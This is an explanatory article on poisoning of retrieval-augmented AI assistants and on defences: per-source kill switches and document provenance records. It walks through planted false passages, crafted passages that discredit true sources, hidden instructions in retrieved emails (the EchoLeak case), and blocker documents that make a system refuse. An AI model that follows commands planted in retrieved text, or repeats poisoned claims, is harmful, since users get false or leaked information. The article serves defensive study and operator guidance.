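# Retrieval corpora as a safety risk: document provenance and switches for disabling single sources

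## How retrieval works and why each source needs its own off switch

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for a question and a language model answers from them. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date and normally includes none of an organisation's internal files. Retrieval lets the model answer from guidance published this morning or from an internal procedures manual. Public information services and office assistants now commonly use RAG.

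A system's corpus is everything it can retrieve from. It usually combines documents from several sources, such as a publisher, a connected drive or a data feed. Different people can write to each source, and many of them do not work for the organisation that runs the assistant. Sooner or later one source will contain something wrong, and the operator will have to decide how much to turn off. A source switch, or per-source kill switch, stops one source from reaching answers while the rest of the system keeps running.

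### From document to answer

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public chatbot, illustrates the steps well because its operators have published a good deal about it. DSIT, the science and technology department, issued a transparency record in October 2025, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers the engineering.

The pipeline begins with collecting documents, and at this stage anyone who can publish in a source can write to the corpus. The GOV.UK Chat team starts with more than 700,000 GOV.UK pages and keeps about 100,000, after dropping whole document types that are likely to contain personal data and some content that would not suit a chatbot. Officials with publishing rights can write to that corpus. HM Treasury built another chatbot, HERMeS, to answer staff questions from its SharePoint files alone, so presumably any employee who can save a file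 in the right place can write to its corpus. Other systems draw on the open web. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) names Wikipedia and Reddit as examples of public sources, and almost anybody can write to those.

Software then cuts each document into chunks, the passages that the system will index and retrieve. The Government Digital Service splits pages along their headings, so that each chunk covers one topic and keeps the headings above it. The 100,000 pages become roughly 700,000 chunks. The operator's own engineers control this step, and they can do damage by accident, because a bad cut can separate a rule from its exception.

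An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages about similar matters get similar lists. A specialised database stores the embeddings in an index. Embedding does not change the text, but whoever controls the embedding model affects which questions a chunk will match. Anyone with permission to write to the database can insert or alter chunks without involving the publisher. Arzanipour and colleagues locate attacks on the integrity of the corpus at this stage, where the system embeds and stores documents. These attacks are usually called poisoning. An attacker poisons a corpus by placing or altering documents so that the system gives the answers the attacker wants.

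The software embeds each question in the same way, compares it with the stored embeddings and picks the k highest-ranked chunks, known as the top-k. GOV.UK Chat adds a second ranking that uses document type to favour more current and relevant pages. The engineers who set those weights strongly influence which text gets used, even though they cannot add any to the corpus.

Finally, the model receives the question and the chunks and produces an answer. People call the answer grounded if it is meant to rest on the retrieved documents. GOV.UK Chat links to the pages it used so that readers can check. Some assistants also store past conversations and retrieve from them later, which means users can write to the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several attacks that plant false records in this kind of memory.

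Their survey covers 135 studies and starts from the observation that an attacker "need not touch the model". Of the 64 papers about attacks, 42 study attacks that begin by tampering with stored content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 papers about defences study protections at that stage. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often anyone attacks a real system.

### Same model, different answers

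Arzanipour and colleagues write the pipeline as two functions. A retriever R selects the chunks, and a generator G, the language model, produces the answer:

chunks = R(question, corpus)

answer = G(question, chunks)

The corpus is an input to the first function, so changing the corpus can change the answer even if R and G stay the same.

The original RAG paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), reports a test of this. The researchers built one index from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and used another from December 2018. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates and asked the system who held each office, switching indexes without retraining anything. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy fell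 to 12% for 2016 leaders and 4% for 2018 leaders.

The paper rightly presents this as an advantage and describes the document index as "human-writable" memory. GOV.UK Chat depends on the same property. Each time someone publishes or updates a page, a message queue sends the new version towards the index. A correction, a mistake or a sabotaged page can therefore reach the public without any work on the model.

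The model does not depend entirely on retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, because the model had learned some facts in training. Turning off a source removes its text from the model's input, but it cannot remove what the model has already learned elsewhere.

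### One bad batch

Take an invented housing authority whose assistant answers questions from tenants, landlords and staff. Its corpus holds 100,000 chunks from six sources.

| Source | Chunks | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 20,000 | The official publisher of the law |
| Agency guidance | 30,000 | Officials at the agency that issues it |
| Internal procedures | 25,000 | The authority's own staff |
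| Supplier's feed | 10,000 | The supplier's employees, and anyone who gets into its systems |
| Old support tickets | 12,000 | Tenants and staff, when they wrote the tickets |
| Web pages | 3,000 | Whoever runs each site |

The supplier sells data on rents and income limits. In one delivery of 400 chunks, four give the wrong income limit for a rent subsidy and the other 396 are fine.

Retrieval selects chunks by their relevance to the question, so four false chunks can do harm even though they are only 0.004% of a 100,000-chunk corpus. A tenant who asks about the subsidy gets chunks about the subsidy, and if k is five, the false ones could fill most of the list. People who ask about parking permits will never see them, so the damage falls almost entirely on the people for whom the answer matters, and it recurs each time one of them asks.

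Suppose the authority finds out when a tenant complains that the assistant told her she earned too much to apply. The assistant had cited a document from the supplier. Staff now know about one false chunk but not the other three, and they don't know whether somebody at the supplier made a typing error or a stranger has the supplier's passwords. They have five options.

| Response | Harm that stops | Service lost | What staff must know first |
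|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the assistant | Every wrong answer, whatever the cause | All of it | That something is badly wrong |
| Swap the model | Probably none: the new model receives the same false text | Little, apart from time for retesting | That the model is at fault, which here it is not |
| Turn off all retrieval | Answers drawn from the four chunks or any other bad document | All six sources and every citation | That the fault lies somewhere in the retrieved text |
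| Disable the supplier's feed | Answers drawn from the four chunks or anything else wrong in the feed | 9,996 sound chunks | Which source supplied the bad text |
| Delete one document | Answers drawn from that document only | Almost nothing | Exactly which documents are bad |

Swapping the model takes work and fixes nothing here. It is still tempting because the model is often the part that operators have controls for. Japan's AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) criticizes current practice because the available controls concern the AI itself, such as its model configuration, and give operators little control over the databases it retrieves from.

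Turning off all retrieval is usually more drastic than it looks. A system instructed to use only official text, as GOV.UK Chat is, would have nothing to answer from. A system without that restriction would fall back on the model's training. In the 2020 paper, the best model without retrieval answered 36.6% of Natural Questions correctly, against 44.5% for the best RAG version. Today's models contain far more general knowledge, but not this authority's internal procedures, and without retrieved documents they have no source to cite. For a housing authority, giving unsourced answers may well be worse than showing a page with a phone number.

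Deletion is the most precise response, but it comes too early because it removes only the false chunk that staff know about. If the other three came from different documents, they stay live. The supplier's next delivery may also bring the deleted document back, and the authority will have lost evidence it needs when it asks the supplier what happened. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, puts the removal of poisoned data under "eradication", which it separates from containment. For containment in a RAG system, it lists "data source quarantine".

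The remaining option is to disable the feed. To do this, staff only need to know where the bad text came from, and the citation in the tenant's complaint already shows that. This assumes that the system recorded which documents it retrieved and that every chunk has a source label, neither of which happens automatically. Disabling the feed also blocks the three false chunks that nobody has found yet.

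The better reason for choosing the source as the unit is that the same people can usually write to all of it. The same employees, software and passwords control all 10,000 chunks in the feed, so a false chunk there gives staff reason to doubt the rest of the feed, but almost no reason to doubt the statutes, which come from other people by another route. The argument is weaker when a source has several independent writers, as a shared drive might, and the operator should then consider dividing it.

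To hide four bad chunks by switching off the whole feed, the authority also hides 9,996 good ones, about 10% of all the sound text in the corpus. This share is the collateral removal. Hiding only the batch would remove 396 good chunks, or 0.4%, and is the better response once staff can show that the problem was confined to that delivery, which they usually can't do in the first hour. Chunk counts are also a poor measure of what the public loses. Tenants will barely notice that the feed is gone if the agency guidance gives the same income limits, but if those figures appear only in the feed, the assistant loses the whole topic and should tell users so. The Government Digital Service takes the general view that where guidance is thin, a partial answer that acknowledges the gap is better than a misleading one.

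The Japanese institute's main argument for this kind of control is that without it, staff may have to shut down the entire system. Its example is a dataset that accidentally contains personal information, when staff cannot find and isolate the affected files or tables. The document is a conceptual framework with invented scenarios and no measurements. Its reasoning seems sound, though, and others give similar advice. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells organisations facing a data exposure to disable the affected connector or source. Salesforce's *Turn Off or Remove a Data Source in Agentforce Coworker* documents a per-source toggle that hides a source from search without deleting its data or index.

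Hiding without deleting also eases a conflict in the official advice. The Coalition for Secure AI advises taking forensic copies before containment begins. The Isle of Man centre says containment should be reversible and should put stopping ongoing harm first. An operator who can only delete has to choose between preserving the evidence and protecting the next tenant who asks a question. Hiding the feed lets the operator protect tenants at once and copy the evidence afterwards, provided incoming deliveries also stop overwriting the stored documents.

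### When to turn off more than one source

A source switch helps only if the authority knows which source to turn off. If the tenant's bad answer had no citation, or the logs are missing, the authority cannot tell whether the feed or one of the other five sources caused it. If it guesses wrong, the harm continues while everyone believes it has stopped. A source switch also doesn't help when the fault is in something all the sources share. For example, an intruder with write access to the index could plant text under any label, including "statutes", so the labels could no longer be trusted.

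New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in the fall of 2023, is an example of a broad failure. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), when reporters tested it in 2024, it wrongly suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city added disclaimers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot "appears to be unable to provide accurate or consistent information". A new mayor called it "functionally unusable" and counted it among possible savings, and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

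The Markup does not trace the errors to any source, and money was part of the motive, so we cannot tell from this case whether a source switch would have helped. But the mistakes covered wages, housing and payment rules, and do not seem to come from one bad feed. An operator who sees errors that widespread and does not know their cause has no single source to turn off. Relying on disclaimers for two years was probably the worst available option.

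The other reason for a wider shutdown is that a wrong answer could do serious harm. If the false chunks had given the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, a tenant who relied on it could have lost her home. If staff are 95% sure that the feed is the only source affected, that is enough to keep answering questions about office opening hours, but not about eviction deadlines. The authority should close the assistant, or at least stop it taking eviction questions, until someone has checked the other sources. The Isle of Man centre suggests another intermediate step, restricting the AI feature to a smaller group of users until staff understand the problem.

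A source switch is still useful after an authority has shut everything down, because it lets the authority bring back the five sources it has checked while the feed stays off. Otherwise, the whole service would have to stay down until the supplier fixed the feed.

### Four reasons to disable a source

The switch is valuable largely because staff can disable a source that has gone bad before they know why. They need to know the reason later, when they decide whether to restore the source and what has to happen first.

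A malicious source exists, at least in part, to mislead. In the housing example, it is most likely to be among the 3,000 web-page chunks, since the authority has no contract with the people who run those sites and may not know who they are. Because the authority has no one to negotiate with and little to repair, it disables the source and, in most cases, leaves it disabled.

A trusted source is compromised when an honest publisher loses control of some of its text. Japan's AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker hides an instruction in a company's own FAQ, and the call-centre assistant begins telling customers that all returns are free. Returns fill the warehouse, and the company suspends its use of AI. In another version of the case, monitoring catches the edit and the system switches to a backup copy of the FAQ. Trust makes this kind of failure worse, because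 a ranking that favours authoritative document types will also favour a tampered document of that type, and staff will be slow to suspect a supplier that has been right for years. The source can go back into use once its publisher has regained control and somebody has checked what changed in the meantime.

Sometimes a source is wrong only because it is out of date. In the world-leaders test, a system with a two-year-old index named 4% of the current leaders correctly. The questions were chosen because their answers had changed, so this figure doesn't show how the system would perform on an ordinary day, but it is a fair guide to the day after a reform. If the legislature rewrites the subsidy rules, much of the information in 30,000 chunks of agency guidance may suddenly be outdated. Disabling the whole source would be drastic, and a notice or a date filter may be enough for small changes.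 When the outdated parts are too numerous or too mixed in with the rest to pick out, the operator can switch the source off until the new edition arrives.

The last reason is that a source can expose confidential text, even if the text is true, current and honestly written. The housing authority's old support tickets are the obvious worry, because tenants write about their health, their debts and their neighbours. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that a code error let Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, pick up emails from the Sent and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Microsoft identified the problem on 21 January 2026.

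Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes how the blocking policy should behave. After the fix reached his organisation, the writer asked Copilot Chat about a fictitious project he had mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. An update on 10 February, about three weeks after Microsoft found the fault, still described the fix as rolling out.

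The control that failed was a rule applied to each email individually. An administrator with a separate switch for turning off email as a source could have stopped the problem that same day, as long as the switch did not depend on the same faulty code. Staff would have been unable to ask the assistant about any of their email, confidential or not, until the fix arrived.

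## How retrieved text can make an answer wrong or unsafe

The supplier's four false chunks harm a tenant only if the retriever picks at least one of them for her question and the model then answers from it instead of from correct text. Most research on poisoned corpora concerns these two steps, which work the same way whether the false text comes from an attacker or from a clerk's mistake. A document with no false statements can also do harm if it contains a command that the model follows or if it is an outdated edition.

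Almost all the precise measurements come from laboratory experiments in which researchers plant the documents. There is much less evidence of harm to real users, and most of it concerns the open web.

### What a false document has to do

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named the two steps the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Let R and G be the retriever and generator as before, p a planted text, q the question and a the answer the attacker wants:

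retrieval condition: p is among R(q, corpus + p)

generation condition: G(q, p) = a

The second line assumes that p is the only document the model receives. The researchers reasoned that a text which produces the wrong answer by itself is more likely to produce it alongside other documents. The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would rank very high but contribute nothing to the answer, and a persuasive paragraph on a slightly different subject might never reach the model.

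PoisonedRAG reports an attack on a system that answered Natural Questions from a corpus of 2,681,468 passages. With five texts added for each targeted question, about 0.0002% of the corpus, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions (the attack success rate). The simulated attacker could add texts but could not read the corpus, query the model or inspect the retriever. The paper cites what it calls a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

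The 97% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so false text could fill the whole list. The housing authority, with four false chunks and a k of five, would be close to this test. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such a test shows whether a model follows the documents it gets but reveals little about how it weighs conflicting ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) addresses part of this objection by limiting the attacker to one text per question. On the Natural Questions dataset, its attack, CorruptRAG, still succeeded 95% to 97% of the time, depending on the variant.

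Planted text often doesn't look odd. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of planted and sound documents retrieved for the same questions and found that many of the pairs were fairly close in meaning, so similarity alone could not reliably separate them. This is to be expected, since a chunk that gives the wrong income limit for a subsidy uses nearly the same words as a chunk that gives the right one.

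These experiments also assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of the 64 attack papers they reviewed as having a broader aim, such as swaying the answers to every future question about a company or topic, or extracting records the attacker can't name beforehand. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such aims. An operator who tests a fixed list of questions after a suspicious delivery therefore learns little about how the system will answer other questions.

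### One false document in four systems

Korn's experiment tested four systems on 921 questions from Natural Questions, with one false document planted per question. All four systems used GPT-5-mini but differed in how they handled documents.

The standard system retrieves ten passages once and answers from them. The agent can search again, rephrase its search and open individual documents until it judges it has enough to answer. The debate system gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, has the copies argue over several rounds, and then writes an answer from the transcript. The recursive system runs a broad search and loads every passage from every article that appears in the results, typically about 2,600 passages. It sifts them by writing code and by calling itself on smaller portions.

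Korn kept only questions for which the ordinary top ten passages included one with the right answer. The test therefore measures what happens when good and bad text are both present.

Korn used two kinds of false document, both giving the same wrong answer. The plain passage was an encyclopedia-style paragraph, which Korn uses to represent honest errors such as outdated entries and conflicting versions of a policy. The crafted passage followed CorruptRAG and was worded to rank high and to discredit any source that contradicted it.

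| System | Correct answers, nothing planted | Plain passage succeeds | Crafted passage succeeds | Wrong answers with crafted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 668 of 921 |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 270 of 921 |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 14 of 921 |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 269 of 921 |

The two middle columns cover only questions that the system had answered correctly before the planting and for which the false passage reached it.

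For an office that runs a help desk, the test with a plain false passage is probably the more important one, since most bad documents are mistakes. The standard system followed the false passage about half the time, and the agent did so about one time in seven. The agent took a median of 11.0 seconds per answer, against 6.4 for the standard system, but the improvement seems worth the extra time.

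The results also show the effect of both conditions. In the standard system, the plain passage reached the model for about 61.5% of questions, and the attack succeeded in 52.1% of those cases. (This is slightly higher than the figure in the table because it includes questions the system had got wrong anyway.) Multiplying the two gives about 32%, close to the 32.8% that Korn measured over all questions. The crafted passage reached the model almost every time and succeeded on 83.0% of all questions. Korn attributes 18 points of the 50-point difference to better retrieval and 32 to more persuasive wording. For the agent, the split was 4 and 30. In both systems, a defence that only keeps suspicious text from ranking high would miss the larger part of the problem, although Korn calls the split a breakdown of observed results, not a demonstration of cause.

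The crafted passage has its lowest success rate against the recursive system, but I would not read too much into that system's lead over the agent. Korn cannot tell whether it reasons better or whether one false passage has less influence among 2,600. The recursive system is also slow, at 79.5 seconds, and because it reads so widely, it came across the plain passage about 94.5% of the time. That passage misled it on 18.7% of all questions, compared with 11.4% for the agent. Korn's success rate also includes answers that mention the false claim without settling on the true one. If we count only wrong answers, the agent and the recursive system are level, as the last column shows.

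That difference in counting explains the debate system's unusual results. It almost never gave a plainly wrong answer. Most of its failures offered both possibilities, and even with nothing planted, it did not settle on one answer for 41.4% of questions. Korn's version differs from the published design and did worse than the published results, so its results are little evidence about debate in general.

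None of the systems did much to warn the user. After correcting for the automated judge's mistakes, Korn estimates that the standard system gave the right answer and pointed out the conflict in 3% to 4% of cases, and the debate system in 10% to 11%. In 63% of its wrong answers, the agent repeated some of the planted document's language about other sources being outdated or incorrect, which gave the user a reason to distrust the true answer.

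All four systems tended to fail on questions with short factual answers, such as income limits, deadlines and phone numbers. They did better on questions with longer answers in several parts.

GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a current model might well resist more of these documents. But the questions came from Wikipedia, so the model could have learned many of the answers in training. It would not have learned a housing authority's internal rules that way.

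### When the model has nothing to check against

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) examines what determines whether a model rejects a false claim. It studies security agents, which are AI systems that look for weaknesses in software and consult public write-ups by other researchers. These write-ups are useful because they appear quickly, often before the software's maker has published anything, but many are unchecked for the same reason.

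The researchers wrote false write-ups, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and tested whether an agent's plan came to depend on the false claim. When no competing account was available, the plan did depend on it in all 23 reported runs across the Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini models. As a result, agents dismissed real vulnerabilities or abandoned the correct approach for one that failed.

But the agents did reject some of the false claims, even when the researchers handed them the write-up directly. Park and colleagues sort claims into three levels by what evidence the agent has against them. At the first level, the agent can check the claim against material at hand, such as the program's source code, and it often caught the error. At the second, it can refute the claim only from what the model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some of these claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted.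 At the third, the contrary evidence is somewhere the agent can't look, and both models accepted the claims.

The tests were small, with 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities, and for some of them the researchers deliberately removed the correct write-ups. Still, the pattern makes sense and applies readily to the housing authority. If a chunk gives a monthly limit that doesn't match the yearly limit two lines below, a model has a fair chance of detecting the mismatch. If it misstates a well-known national law, the model may have learned the correct version in training. But if the local income limit appears only in the supplier's feed, the model has nothing to check it against.

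Telling the agents to verify claims, or having them retrieve from several sources, helped when better evidence was available but much less when it was scarce. When only one source supplies a fact, the assistant is least able to catch that source's errors, but the operator can't disable the source without also losing the fact.

### Genuine documents, wrong answers

Suppose the supplier's figures were all correct when published, but the corpus holds the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. Their embeddings will be very similar because the texts differ only in the year and some numbers, and a tenant's question probably won't mention a year. The retriever can easily return the wrong edition, and even when it returns the right one, the model may take its figure from another edition retrieved with it.

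Seekr, an AI vendor, tried to measure these two errors separately in a study published in November 2026. Sugue (2026) reports in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* that the company asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which look similar from year to year.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
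| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search across all statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The correct statement was present in both of the first two rows, so the difference between them reflects errors the model made despite having it. Llama went from 76 right answers to 68, and Qwen from 74 to 70. A change of four questions out of 80 could easily be luck, though the drop in both models makes the effect somewhat more believable. I would want a larger sample before relying on its size.

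The collapse in the last row is much harder to attribute to chance. According to the study, most of it came from retrieval selecting the wrong record. The percentages in that row cover only the questions the models answered, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Both models also date from 2024. The study's main argument is that ordinary accuracy tests are not enough, and a vendor may benefit if customers agree. But the argument is reasonable, because an accuracy score doesn't show whether an operator should repair the search or the model.

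Stronger systems make a subtler version of the same mistake. *NumTrace* (2026) traced figures given by AI financial analysts back to the filings they cited, looking for correct numbers with wrong descriptions. A reviewer who checks only that the number appears in the cited document would miss these errors. On questions about financial statements, the share of claims with such an error ranged from 0.7% to 5.4% across three agents. In the study as a whole, 64% of the errors attached the figure to the wrong concept and 13% to the wrong period.

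Only about 2% of the claims scored in that study had plainly wrong values, and one example came from a filing that a later one had replaced. In such a case, the citation is real and the quotation is accurate, but the answer is out of date. An employee who secretly altered one figure in a genuine document would deliberately create a similar near-duplicate.

### Commands hidden in documents

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved chunks as one stream of text. Developers label each part and train the model to treat the parts differently, but the training only makes the model tend to respect the labels. A database can accept a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that nothing typed in the name field can run as a command. Language models have no equivalent barrier to stop them from following instructions in a retrieved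 chunk.

Stripping commands out of retrieved documents would not work, because useful documents are full of them. "Report any change in income within ten days" is an instruction that the assistant should pass on to tenants. A hidden line telling the assistant to recommend a particular law firm has the same grammatical form. The two differ in whom they address and whether the writer had the authority to give the instruction, which the wording may not reveal. When a model follows an instruction like the hidden one as if its user had given it, researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

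The best-known case in a deployed product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it would retrieve the email along with internal files, and the instructions could make it leak text from those files without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak shows that a deployed product was vulnerable but is not a case of known harm.

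Calling an inbox an "internal" source can be misleading, because anyone who has the address can send text to it.

A hidden command works only if the system retrieves the text containing it, and in the 2024 tests this was a handicap. Zou and colleagues compared their attack with five others, including prompt injection, and all five had success rates below 70% on Natural Questions. They also cited earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. A false fact contains no instruction for such a detector to find. Xu and colleagues argue that better-aligned models and injection detectors may reduce the harm once a document has reached the model, but neither prevents someone from poisoning the corpus.

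If the assistant follows a command in a retrieved document, the damage can extend beyond the answers on one topic that a false income limit would affect. The command can affect anything the assistant is able to do, including sending messages or reading other files, so the danger grows with each tool the operator connects.

### Documents that stop the system answering

An attacker may only want to stop a system from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that one planted document, which they called a blocker document, could do this for a particular question. The system would reply that it lacked the information or that answering would be unsafe.

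The user sees a polite refusal, which makes the system look careful, and the operator may see nothing. A tenant who gets a wrong figure might eventually complain, but one who is told that the assistant has no information on rent subsidies will probably believe it, and nobody will investigate. A company could benefit if the missing answer was about its own safety record.

Korn's results suggest that a document can have a similar effect without being designed for it. After one crafted passage per question was added to the debate system's corpus, the share of answers that offered several possibilities without choosing one rose from 29.6% to 52.2%, and the share with no definite answer rose from 11.7% to 19.4%. Together, these went from 41% to 72% of questions. The system's design made it less likely to choose between conflicting sources, so anyone able to create a conflict could keep it from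 giving a clear answer.

The common advice to have an assistant hold back when its documents disagree reduces confident errors, and it is surely right for eviction deadlines. But it also gives anyone who can write to any of the assistant's sources some control over what it will discuss. Operators who follow this advice should count refusals by topic and treat a sudden increase as a possible sign of tampering.

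### Harmless documents and weaker refusals

The problems described so far all involve flawed or outdated documents. However, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An et al., 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval could make models less safe, and that even a safe model combined with safe documents could produce unsafe answers.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but they do most of this training and testing without retrieved documents. Adding documents to the prompt may make a model less likely to refuse, possibly because the instruction to answer from them competes with its learned habit of refusing. The documents may also supply technical details that the model would otherwise lack, and details from a safety manual can help someone who wants to cause an accident.

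Attackers can exploit retrieval for the same end. Xu and colleagues list an attack called PANDORA that plants harmful material in the corpus so that the model will draw on it. But the finding about safe documents matters more to an ordinary operator because that problem can occur without an attacker. Disabling single sources also does little to fix it if every document is acceptable and the trouble lies in the combination.

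A model developer's safety results therefore may not hold for a system built on that model. The housing authority would need to test how the finished assistant responds to dangerous requests with its real corpus attached, and repeat some of those tests when it adds a large new source.

### The open web

Unlike laboratory researchers, who decide what enters the corpus, the people who run an AI search tool on the open web learn what it has retrieved at about the same time as their users.

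*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports a test of how hard it is to get invented material into live products. Researchers made up a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Within a week, four tools that search the English-language web were citing it. The researchers' attempts on other topics mostly failed, which fits what Park and colleagues found with security agents. An invented concept has no genuine pages about it, so the planted pages are retrieved almost by default and nothing else in the results contradicts them. Planted pages on an established subject face more competition. The experiment used real products, but the researchers planted the text and the concept was fictitious, so it provides little evidence about harm to users.

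Political groups are trying something similar on a larger scale. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a coordinated network of fake local news sites across 14 US states. Researchers think the network is meant to make chatbots favour particular candidates. Local races are a sensible target because few genuine outlets cover them. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* reports similar concerns about a Russian propaganda network called Pravda, which the ratings company NewsGuard exposed. Such sites are good evidence of what their operators want. To show an effect, somebody would have to find the planted claims in chatbot answers, then show that voters saw those answers and were influenced by them.

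Such networks may also be trying to influence both retrieval and training. A page can be retrieved for an answer today and also end up in the training data for next year's model, but blocking the site from retrieval helps only with the first.

The clearest case involving ordinary users is a phone-number scam. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports on research by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz into a campaign others have called Dark Sourcery. Scammers publish false customer-service numbers where search engines and chatbots will pick them up. Someone who asks how to cancel a flight gets a legitimate-looking number for a professional-sounding call centre, which offers to help but charges far more than the official fee.

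The researchers found active attacks on 374 brands, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks, with thousands of new posts a day. Those figures measure the scammers' effort. Globes doesn't report how many people called or how much money was lost, so the harm appears to be real but its size is unknown.

Most of the brands the researchers contacted replied that their own systems had not been breached, which was true but did not help their customers. Google classified reports of misleading AI-generated information as outside its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. This variation makes the fault harder to confirm, but if a chatbot gives out a scammer's number one time in ten, many people will still get it, and a test that returns the right number proves little. A log of what the system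 retrieved for the original answer would be better evidence than asking again.

Many of the campaign's posts are on government and university websites, so an operator who admits only those domains would still let them in. A university may well vouch for its course catalogue without knowing what a stranger has posted elsewhere on its site, and an operator who treats the whole domain as one source would trust both equally. Taking a post down does not reliably solve the problem either, because the researchers found that AI tools kept using copies from web archives such as archive.org. An operator who had disabled the original site would still retrieve the scammer's number from the archive.

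## What a governed document's provenance record should contain

The source label on the chunk that gave the tenant the wrong income limit identifies the feed that the housing authority's staff need to hide. They will soon also need to know what else arrived in the same delivery, who accepted it, and whether the figure was already wrong when the supplier sent it.

A document's provenance is the record of where it came from, who vouches for it, and what people and software have done to it since. A governed document has a named owner, a version, a status and rules for its use, and the operator keeps these in the provenance record. Much of the record has to be made when the document arrives, because a later delivery may overwrite the file, and nobody could then work out what it used to contain.

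### One complete record

This is a record for the document that misled the tenant. All the entries are fictional.

| Field | Entry | What staff need to know in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | SUP-0417 | Which document is this, whatever its file name or address? |
| Version | 7 | Which edition did the tenant's answer come from? |
| Content hash | One for the file as received, one for the text extracted from it | Has anyone changed the text since it arrived? |
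| Source | Supplier's feed | Which switch hides it? |
| Owner | Manager of the rent subsidy programme | Who can say what the right figure is? |
| Approver | Data officer, 3 November 2026; checked format and dates, not figures | Who let it in, and after what checks? |
| Dates in force | 1 November 2026 to 31 October 2027 | Did these limits apply on the day she asked? |
| Status | Current; replaces version 6 | Should the assistant be using it at all? |
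| Access rights | Public | Who could have received the same answer? |
| Permitted uses | General questions about eligibility; not decisions on applications | Did anyone use it for something more serious? |
| Ingestion batch | SUP-2026-11-03, 400 chunks | What else arrived with it? |
| Processing steps | Spreadsheet converted to text, then cut by heading into three chunks | Did the authority's own software cause the error? |
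| Embedding-model version | 3.1 | If search results changed after an upgrade, which chunks did the upgrade affect? |

The identifier, version and hash overlap, but each can be useful where the others are not. If the supplier renames the file, the identifier still connects the new edition to the old one. The publisher declares the version number, so if an employee changes a figure, secretly or by mistake, and leaves the version unchanged, only the hash will differ.

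The owner and the approver should normally be different people. The owner runs the programme and can say what the correct limit is. The approver can explain how the wrong limit got in, which is much easier if her entry lists what she checked. Here she did not compare the figures with the agency's notice, so staff now have reason to doubt the figures in every delivery she approved the same way, including those from other sources.

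The record should include the processing steps because an error may not be the supplier's fault. If the original spreadsheet has the right limit and the extracted text has the wrong one, the authority's converter probably misread a column. Hiding the feed would stop this error but leave the converter running on other sources. Staff can compare the two versions only if the authority kept the original file.

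The status field needs at least three values. A superseded document was right for its time and may still be the best source for a tenant asking about last year's claim. A withdrawn document should not be used to answer a question about any date. Officially corrected documents fall somewhere between the two. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, gives the example of Directive 2002/15/EC, an EU law on working time in road transport. Its French text originally required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and the EU later corrected this to two. Such a correction does not alter the original publication, so a reader who checks an answer of "one year" against the original will find it confirmed. Gracia therefore recommends a field that links each document to its correction or its consolidated text.

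Staff should add to the record without overwriting earlier entries. They need the status for each day since 3 November, not just today's, to find out who else may have received the wrong limit.

### What the chunks inherit

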